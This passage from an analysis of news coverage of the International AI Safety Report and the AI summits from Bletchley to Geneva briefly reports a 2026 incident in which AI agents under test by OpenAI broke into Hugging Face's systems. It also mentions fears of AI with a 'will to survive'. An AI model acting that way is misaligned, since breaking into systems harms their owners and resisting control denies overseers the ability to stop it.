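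The press release also made AI sound more capable than the report did. It said that AI agents could now finish some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours", while the report's own list gives about half an hour for tasks they could complete reliably. These can both be true, since a system may sometimes finish a long task that it can't finish reliably, but a reporter who relied on the release would have missed the word "reliably". One Vietnamese business site ran the release almost unchanged, with a new introductory sentence.

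### Who was warning about loss of control?

In February 2025, Free Malaysia Today and Kenya's Standard both used AFP's headline "International report warns against loss of control over AI". The headline attributes to the report a warning that Bengio gave while presenting it at a university in Paris, eight days after publication. According to the article, he feared that people might lose control of AI systems in the longer term, perhaps because the systems had "their own will to survive".

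Milmo quoted the report's passage on how experts disagree about loss of control. Some thought it was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others saw it as a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because the consequences would be severe. The headline fits the last two views but leaves out the first. "AI pioneer fears loss of control, but experts disagree" would have been accurate and only slightly longer.

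Bengio had also been more reassuring, telling the Guardian that AI agents could not yet plan far ahead and that a system without that ability was "hardly going to be able to escape our control". This is consistent with what he told his audience in Paris, because the Guardian remark was about the AI of early 2025 and the Paris remark was about future AI. Readers could not tell from the AFP headline whether he meant current or future systems.

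Free Malaysia Today also added a photo caption saying the report had "pushed for tighter regulations", but in the article that call came from Bengio himself. The think tank IISD made a similar but smaller mistake in 2026 when it wrote that the report "recommends" combining several safeguards. The report concluded that combining safeguards works better than relying on one, but it did not tell any government to require this.

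### The "godfather of AI"

Many journalists introduced Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, which made it easier to confuse him with the report. *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'* (Clarke, 2025), a Sky News article from the week before the Paris summit, used the label in its first sentence and then called him the "author" of the safety report, although other experts also contributed. CBS News still used the label in November 2026, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

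Bengio earned the nickname "godfather of AI" with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for their work on the technique behind modern AI. Reporters can use the nickname to show quickly why he is worth listening to, and to add the drama of an inventor who fears his own invention. But LeCun dismisses the fear of extinction, so having helped invent the technology doesn't establish who is right about its dangers. AFP mentioned the Turing Award and Milmo called Bengio a "world-leading computer scientist", which established his expertise without the drama.

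Journalists had good reason to interview Bengio, the report's chair, because he is easier to understand than a 298-page document. But he also campaigns for stronger safety rules. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent its chair's views, which suggests that some people confuse the two.

### DeepSeek and the news of the week

The first full report came out in the week that DeepSeek's cheap chatbot alarmed investors, and journalists soon linked the two. The Associated Press article, also carried by Carrier Management (2025), a magazine for insurance executives, mentioned DeepSeek in its second paragraph as an example of the contest between the United States and China. A week later, Clarke described an AI arms race "triggered by recent panic over Chinese chatbot DeepSeek". AFP quoted Bengio as saying that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for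 safety".

The report's review of the evidence ended in early December 2024, weeks before DeepSeek released its new model, so Bengio's remarks about DeepSeek were his own comments on the news rather than findings from the report. His point was reasonable, since companies that are afraid of falling behind have less time for testing. But readers could easily have thought that 96 experts had studied DeepSeek and found it dangerous.

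A summary of older research needs a connection to current events to get into a newspaper, so DeepSeek probably got the report more readers. But it also made an account of several years of research part of a story about who was winning the AI race.

### Alarm or doubt

Some reporters emphasized the more alarming side of the experts' disagreements. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* described existing safety practices in its headline as "insufficient". This is close to the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that safeguards still had serious weaknesses, but it omits the finding that they were improving.

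Computer Weekly emphasised doubt, beginning with the finding that AI's path was "deeply uncertain". Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026), published by the British public relations institute, put "evidence gaps" in its heading. These descriptions are accurate, but readers may take uncertainty as a reason not to worry. The International AI Safety Report said AI progress might stall by 2030, continue at its recent speed, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research, so a government that prepares only for a stall has misunderstood the finding.

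Even brief coverage could convey disagreement and uncertainty. According to the line under Milmo's 2025 headline, the effect on work was likely to be profound, but "opinion on risk of human extinction varies". In its section on AI companions, the Guardian's 2026 list gave OpenAI's figures on users in distress, but added that there was no clear evidence that chatbots caused mental health problems, and that people who already had such problems might simply use chatbots more.

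### Did the United States walk away?

The Associated Press reported in January 2025 that 30 countries, including the United States and China, had backed the first full report, and called this "rare cooperation" between the two. A year later, a newsletter ran the headline "The US Just Walked Away From Global AI Safety". The article, *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026), drew on a news story in which Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts but declined to support the final version.

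The 2026 edition's list of nominees does not include anyone from the United States. It names nominees from 29 countries, including China and Britain, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio regretted the American absence and thought that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The newsletter also quoted him as calling the American decision "largely symbolic", but those were the journalist's words.

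Both the praise in 2025 and the dismay in 2026 gave American support too much weight. A government can nominate an expert without endorsing the report's findings. Governments had also chosen the panel for the first edition while Joe Biden was president, and that edition came out only nine days after Donald Trump took office. The "rare cooperation" was therefore little evidence of the new administration's policy.

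The newsletter's headline was misleading in another way. The US federal government had withdrawn, but Americans stayed heavily involved. The 2026 writing team included researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT, and the companies that reviewed drafts included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Nobody has established why the United States declined to support the report. The newsletter treated the answer as obvious, because the United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* supports that guess, reporting that American officials opposed all multilateral AI governance at a UN debate in 2025. But the report makes no recommendations, so it doesn't govern anyone, and the United States signed the New Delhi declaration less than three weeks after declining to support the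 report. Officials may have objected to the word "safety", to something in the text or to the whole exercise.

At least one article in Chinese state media passed up an obvious opportunity to criticise the American government. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, for China Daily, covered a seminar in Washington about the report without mentioning the missing American nominee. Xu presented the report as a case for international cooperation and drew attention to China's share of the world's notable AI models (24.2 per cent in 2024) and its rules on AI safety.

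### Missing from the summits

The organisers published each full edition about two weeks before a summit so that governments could use it there. The report got some coverage of its own as a result, but it was old news by the time reporters reached Paris or New Delhi.

Coverage of the Paris summit focused on investment and JD Vance, and AFP's story about Bengio's presentation was one of the few to mention the report. In New Delhi, the BBC's Zoe Kleinman cited the report's figures on AI adoption, while Fortune brought the report into a story about bad organisation through an anecdote about Bengio being stuck in traffic. Influence covered the summit and the report in the same monthly round-up but didn't connect them.

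The governments made the report easy to overlook. Neither summit's declaration was specific about severe risks, so reporters could summarise what countries had agreed without mentioning the report's evidence. Yet Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who announced the New Delhi declaration, had written a foreword to the report that month. He called safety and security "critical priorities", and the organisers reissued their press release, International AI Safety Report (2026), to include his comments. Journalists could have asked him why the declaration then left out the word "safety".

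### A second panel, and no date for a third report

As of December 2026, the organisers do not seem to have announced a third edition. The next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, would be an obvious occasion for one. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page directs readers to a separate website for "updates and future reports".

The UN has set up its own 40-member scientific panel. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and covered a wider range of subjects than the International AI Safety Report, including human rights, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The UN plans regular assessments and shorter briefs, much like the Key Updates.

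The new panel has already received a stranger headline than any about the old report, The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. Bengio had said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, but the newspaper wrote that the harm could be to science. In its headline for social media, it accurately described AI as "outpacing scientific understanding, government policy".

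The panel's first brief, in September, was about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control (a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it) had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

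Seven months earlier, in February, the International AI Safety Report had found that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Its finding differs from the UN panel's partly because the two defined loss of control differently. The report defined it as a situation with no clear way to regain control, and the panel as one in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. People did stop the agents in the Hugging Face incident, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Even so, an article that relied on the February finding would give readers an outdated picture of the danger.

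## What explains the change in coverage?

The host seems to have set the subject of most early stories about each summit, and a quarrel or mishap then dominated the headlines. Boredom with summits explains the least of the change. These judgements are based on individual articles, because the large counts of AI stories did not compare summits and their samples end before the Paris summit.

### What researchers have counted

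Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language AI stories that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list and classify the harms in each article. Of the 16,312 articles from 27 countries that mentioned any harm, 50.6 per cent covered what the researchers called societal risks, chiefly economic damage and the use of AI to deceive people. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent of the articles overall, with a share of 9 per cent in Europe and the Middle East and the lowest share in Africa.

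That is less than the headlines of November 2023 might suggest, but it is an average over 34 months and could hide a sharp rise in the week of Bletchley. The researchers also put instructions for making biological weapons under "content safety", alongside child abuse material and toxic speech. Such weapons were among the main dangers on Bletchley's official agenda, so they might not have counted a report on that agenda as existential.

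The researchers' software could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages, so newspapers such as the Financial Times probably had little weight in the sample. GPT-4o made many mistakes in sorting harms. The researchers tested it on 1,060 harms that two of them had sorted by hand, and it scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They reported only the six types of risk that it detected fairly reliably, including existential risk.

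*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, applies a different list of risks to 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. In South Africa, 44.6 per cent of the articles dealt with economic, social or environmental harm, compared with 36.8 per cent in Britain and 28.9 per cent in India. Indian outlets also had the lowest share of articles on discrimination and toxic content.

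The six-country study had no separate category for extinction. It grouped extinction under failures of AI systems, together with complaints that ChatGPT's safeguards break easily, so two newspapers could get the same score for quite different stories. In the United States, left-leaning outlets tended to write about the weak safeguards and right-leaning ones about catastrophe.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) provides the best evidence of a change over time. It covers 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch (31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023). The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842. The share containing language about danger, which included crime and deception as well as catastrophe, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

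Ryazanov and colleagues also read 400 of the sentences about danger themselves. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud, but mentions of vague threats from AI also roughly doubled.

The newest study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, October 2026), compares regions using articles from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and 9 September 2024. Piper and Pearman used two AI models to rate each article's tone and state the lesson it conveyed. About 33 per cent of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions.

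However, North American articles on other subjects were even more negative, at about 41 per cent. North American outlets were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson about AI, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for tone. If an American newspaper covered the New Delhi summit more negatively than an Indian one did, much of the difference could be due to the American paper's usual tone.

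None of these four studies can show how coverage changed from summit to summit. Ryazanov and colleagues' sample ends five months before Bletchley. The other three samples include Bletchley and Seoul, but don't separate coverage of the summits from other AI coverage.

### Why keyword counts mislead

Counting the newspaper articles that match search terms such as "AI" and "existential risk" can overstate how much attention the subject received. For *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) searched British newspapers from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 for a long list of terms related to an AI takeover and found 423 articles. Only 196 of them (46 per cent) were relevant, and most of those mentioned the subject in passing. In the five articles that Horváthová analysed closely, the writer usually quoted somebody influential on the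 threat of extinction and then moved on to something else.

An error of this size would matter less if it were constant. Suppose a search for the extinction theme found 400 articles around Bletchley and 400 around New Delhi, but 46 per cent of the first group were relevant and only 20 per cent of the second. The number of relevant articles would have fallen by more than half, from 184 to 80, even though the search totals were the same.

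The share of useful search results varies a lot between studies, partly because researchers search for different things. Piper and Pearman kept 8,924 of 48,201 articles, or 19 per cent, because they were mainly about AI. The false matches included articles about the airline Air India. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) kept 74 of 318 Swedish opinion pieces, or 23 per cent.

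Horváthová's count peaked in May 2023, almost six months before Bletchley, but May was the last month in the sample. The count therefore can't show whether British newspapers had lost interest in extinction by the time of the summit. Coverage could have peaked much higher in November. The sample also ends on the day that hundreds of executives and academics published their joint statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

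The thesis is still good evidence that the subject was in the news before the summit. Horváthová also cites Roe and Perkins, who classed 37 per cent of British AI headlines from the first five months of 2023 as warnings of "impending danger". A similar search on 8 June by Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, found an unchecked total of about 200 articles in the British press since 2007. The latest, published in the Times nearly five months before the summit opened, was headlined "US will join Sunak summit to rein in 'existential' AI risk".

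### Four explanations

The table sets out what the coverage of each summit should have looked like if one explanation were enough.

| Explanation | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters follow the host's agenda | Dangers of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Investment and AI in the public interest | Development and the Global South |
| They follow disagreement among powerful officials | Little argument, since China and the West agreed | Little argument | A fierce argument over regulation | Little argument, since nearly everyone signed |
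| They follow personalities and incidents | Sunak and Musk | Very few stories | Vance | The robot dog and the raised fists |
| They tire of repeated events | Most coverage | Less | Less again | Least |

### The host's agenda

The host's agenda best explains what the early stories were about. Coverage moved from danger to investment to development, as the hosts' announcements did. Some of the match is accurate reporting, since the meetings were about different things.

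National habits, rather than the host's influence, could explain why coverage matched the summit's agenda. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a comparison by Weili Wang and colleagues of British, Chinese and Indian coverage from 2011 to 2022. They found that debates about AI reflected each country's priorities, hopes and fears. Indian newspapers might have written about AI and development whatever Narendra Modi's officials put on the programme. But Devex, the BBC and the Independent also wrote about development when covering the New Delhi summit, which suggests that the host, or at least the location, influenced coverage.

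The explanation fails once a summit is under way. Britain wanted credit for an international agreement, but columnists wrote about Elon Musk. France wanted to display unity, but most reports led with the two governments that refused to sign the summit's declaration. South Korea promoted a business pledge that the English-language press hardly covered. At Bletchley, reporters also went further than the host by writing about extinction, a word the governments left out of their declaration.

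Press coverage may also have influenced the decision to hold the summit. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the language of danger had increased by the end of May 2023, before newspapers were reporting plans for a British summit. Sunak remembered the idea as coming from a meeting with the heads of AI companies, but he also read the papers. The coverage and the summit could also both have been reactions to ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it.

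### Disagreement among officials

In 1990 the American political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed the "indexing" hypothesis, which holds that journalists adjust the range of opinions in the news to the range among powerful officials. If the main parties and branches of government agree on a policy, its critics get little space, even when they have good arguments and many supporters. If officials disagree, reporters can quote outside critics as part of a recognised dispute. Bennett's main example was American aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s. Opponents of the policy got more space in the New York Times while Congress was resisting it, and less after Congress gave way.

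Paris fits the hypothesis well. JD Vance attacked European regulation in front of European leaders, which turned AI regulation into a two-sided dispute that any political reporter could describe. Seoul fits too, because the governments had negotiated most of the texts beforehand and had little left to argue about in public.

The treatment of campaigners at Bletchley also supports this explanation, though less obviously. Reporters often put their complaints about present harms well below the warnings about humanity's future. When Kamala Harris made a similar case, it became part of the American government's position, and reporters covered her speech in its own right.

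The hypothesis fits the New Delhi summit least well. The United States, China and Britain all signed the declaration, so critics should have received little coverage. Instead, much of the coverage was scornful. Social media users exposed the robot dog, and the opposition Congress party's attacks on the government then kept the story in the news. Perhaps journalists hold back criticism only when officials agree about how well a summit is run, as well as about AI.

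In Paris, no powerful government was defending the Bletchley agenda, so the hypothesis predicts that the agenda's supporters would fade from view. Dario Amodei, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark still got their complaints into print, but they appeared more often in newsletters and commentary than in the first news reports, roughly as Bennett would have expected.

Politicians may also matter less in AI news than in foreign policy news. Bruinsma and colleagues sorted their 74 Swedish opinion pieces, published from 2000 to 25 October 2023, by the writers' affiliations. Academics wrote 31, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10, while company and university writers co-wrote the other four. The researchers concluded that academics were leading a kind of debate that Swedish politicians have traditionally led. However, newspapers publish opinion pieces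 partly to hear from outsiders, and the sample ends a week before the Bletchley summit. Reporters probably depend on officials much more at a summit, where governments are the hosts and the main guests.

### Companies as sources

Bennett was writing about governments, but the heads of AI companies are as prominent at these summits as most ministers. Reporters relied heavily on the industry long before Bletchley. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, describes an analysis of eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. According to Nielsen, who dates the work to 2018, nearly 60 per cent of the articles were tied to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Brennen and Nielsen argue that such coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims and made AI look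 like a private commercial matter, with little for governments to do.

Press coverage could have shifted from extinction to investment simply because reporters repeated what company executives said, even without government influence. As Nerlich notes, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. In February 2025, Google's Sundar Pichai told the Paris summit that the biggest risk could be missing out, and a year later companies announced investments at the New Delhi summit.

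This account has two problems. The Seoul commitments came from the most famous AI companies but still got little separate attention. And not all the executives had changed their message. In New Delhi, Sam Altman warned of a possible global dictatorship, but many more readers heard that he had refused to hold Amodei's hand. Editors still chose what to use from the material executives gave them.

More recent research also suggests that journalists do more than repeat the industry's claims. Magalhães and Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found less hype than critics had assumed. All three newspapers covered struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared AI with nuclear weapons. But they tended to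 treat AI's arrival as inevitable and only its direction as undecided. Magalhães thinks this still served the interests of large technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology.

If the same habit carried over to the summits, stories about extinction and stories about investment shared the assumption that more powerful AI was coming. A reporter at Bletchley could ask how to survive it, and a reporter in Paris could ask which country would profit, without either asking whether anyone should build it. Protesters outside the Bletchley summit were raising that question.

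The industry's influence is also hard to separate from language about leaders in general. Ryazanov and colleagues found that words for leaders and for people making statements became more common in AI stories after ChatGPT. Their category for leaders combined executives with presidents and lawmakers, so the increase does not show which of them reporters were following. Some of the increase in statements occurred because journalists had begun to quote chatbots.

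### People and mishaps

Personalities and incidents best explain the most memorable headlines. Musk, Vance and a Chinese robot dog gave reporters something they could describe in one sentence, while the Seoul summit had no equivalent.

The problem with this explanation is that it can account for almost any result. If the robot in New Delhi had really been Indian, reporters would have had plenty of other mishaps to choose from. An explanation can't be proved wrong if the incident it relies on is chosen afterwards, so this one also needs to predict something about the coverage from before the incident.

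Mishaps and personalities explain little of the change in coverage. When the New Delhi summit opened, before the robot became a scandal, DW and Dawn were already using "safety" to refer to threats to jobs and children, so something other than a mishap had changed the word's meaning in these stories since 2023. In Paris, Vance's speech gave reporters a person to focus on, but they would have covered two governments' refusal to sign the document even if he had stayed in Washington, because it was a policy decision.

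### Boredom with summits

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed about a newly discovered problem and is keen to solve it, then learns how much a solution would cost and gradually loses interest. Journalists who had covered Bletchley may have gone through a similar cycle by the time they reached Seoul, as the writers who predicted a "curse of the sequel" expected.

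But coverage picked up again in Paris and New Delhi, and Seoul's small size explains the earlier drop more easily.

A more plausible version is that reporters tired of writing about extinction but stayed interested in the summits. That would explain why the subject had almost vanished from the main stories by February 2026. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot settle this, because their participants read a few headlines once, and boredom takes longer to develop. But reporters were still covering the subject outside the summits. In November 2026, CBS News put Yoshua Bengio's warning about "huge dangers" in a headline. Extinction had mostly dropped out of the official programme by the Paris summit, and reporters at a summit write mainly about what happens there.

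### A comparison that could decide between them

To test these explanations, a researcher would need to compare the same outlets at all four summits over periods of equal length, such as the two weeks before and after each opening. The sample should include newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies from each host country, the United States and some countries that have never hosted. It should also include publications in French, Korean and Hindi, because all four large studies used only English-language articles. Paid archives would provide the newspapers that Allaham and colleagues could not access because of paywalls.

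Comparing the same outlets across summits matters because the mix of reporters changes from place to place. Suppose 80 out of 100 stories about one summit come from North American outlets and 20 from Indian ones, and the next summit reverses those numbers. Piper and Pearman found that about 33 per cent of AI news was negative in North America and about 14 per cent in the other regions. At those rates, the number of negative stories would fall from 29 to 18 even if no outlet changed its tone. A change in the mix of political leanings among the outlets could have a similar effect. In Allaham and colleagues' 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-leaning ones.

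The search should use the names of the summits and their host cities, because a search for "existential risk" would find only stories that already had that frame. The number of summit stories should be compared with each outlet's total AI coverage that month, since outlets published over six times as many AI stories in the months after ChatGPT's release as in the months before. Twenty articles on a summit mean more in a newspaper that ran 100 AI stories that month than in one that ran 1,000. For agency reports, the researcher should count both the original articles and their reprints. If 30 newspapers print the same Reuters story, 30 sets of readers may see it, but one agency decided how to write it.

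At least two people should then read a random sample of articles from each summit. They would note the problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy (Entman's four parts of a frame) given in the headline and opening paragraphs, and who supplied each one. Software could sort the remaining articles if its results matched theirs closely enough. Researchers would have to check this separately for each summit, because a model that recognises talk of extinction in 2023 may do worse with stories about farming apps in 2026.

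Even with perfect totals, a researcher would have only four summits to compare, and almost any explanation could fit them because so much changed at once. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the host changed, attendance grew enormously, the American president changed, and AI became far more capable.

Comparing coverage day by day within a summit would be more useful. If reporters follow officials, news stories should have mentioned campaigners on present harms higher up after Harris spoke on 1 November 2023. If they follow incidents, the same newspapers' articles about New Delhi should differ sharply before and after 17 February 2026, when the clip of the robot spread. The host's influence should be strongest before the opening, when there is little to report except announcements, and a researcher could measure how much of each article repeats them. Testing for boredom would require comparing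 how much space the same outlets gave each summit, adjusted for the summit's size.

### Early coverage of Geneva

The Geneva summit in June 2027 will provide a fifth case, and researchers can write down their predictions beforehand. The early articles mostly repeat the Swiss government's message. When President Guy Parmelin announced the Geneva summit while in New Delhi, Swissinfo quoted him calling the city "the epicentre of multilateralism". In July, the regional broadcaster La Télé carried a Swiss news agency's report, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), which closely follows a speech by the minister Albert Rösti. The report mentions arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, all threats that Rösti named, but not loss of control over AI.

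Two days later, the Indian agency ANI covered another of Rösti's speeches in *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). It added a Swiss ambassador's remark about the handover from Modi's summit, which linked the Geneva summit to India for Indian readers. This is a small example of the national priorities that Wang and colleagues described.

In August the Swiless government set out its plans, and the press reported them the same day. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) announced a "broad outline". In the Swiss trade magazine ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) led with the strategy, the budget of nearly 6 million francs and the appointment of Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to direct the preparations. Its byline names a journalist and "NetzKI Bot", apparently the publisher's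 AI tool (KI is German for AI). Such tools further reduce the work of turning an official announcement into an article, which was already small.

The government also attaches its theme to events run by others. BAKOM describes a series of preliminary meetings called "Road to Geneva", whose organisers can advertise them on the summit's website. In September, ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) covered one of them, a gathering in Lausanne on digital trust, sovereignty and security. Without the official label, it would probably have been an ordinary local technology event.

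The one hint of a less flattering story came in Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), which mentioned the Geneva summit's rather small budget, but only to report that Rösti was convinced it would succeed anyway. Journalists openly predicted that Seoul would be a disappointment, but they did so in the last few weeks before that summit. The Geneva articles appeared more than eight months ahead, so the comparison is unfair.

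These few articles, most of them Swiss, support the view that the host has most influence early on. They offer little evidence on the other explanations, because nobody has yet refused to sign anything and there has been no incident like the one with the robot. If the host's influence lasts, "trust" should still be in the headlines next June. If reporters follow officials, a public objection from Washington would replace it. If reporters are bored with the summits, Geneva should get fewer stories than New Delhi did. But the Geneva summit is planned as two days in a conference centre, and a smaller event would probably get less coverage even if reporters were still interested.
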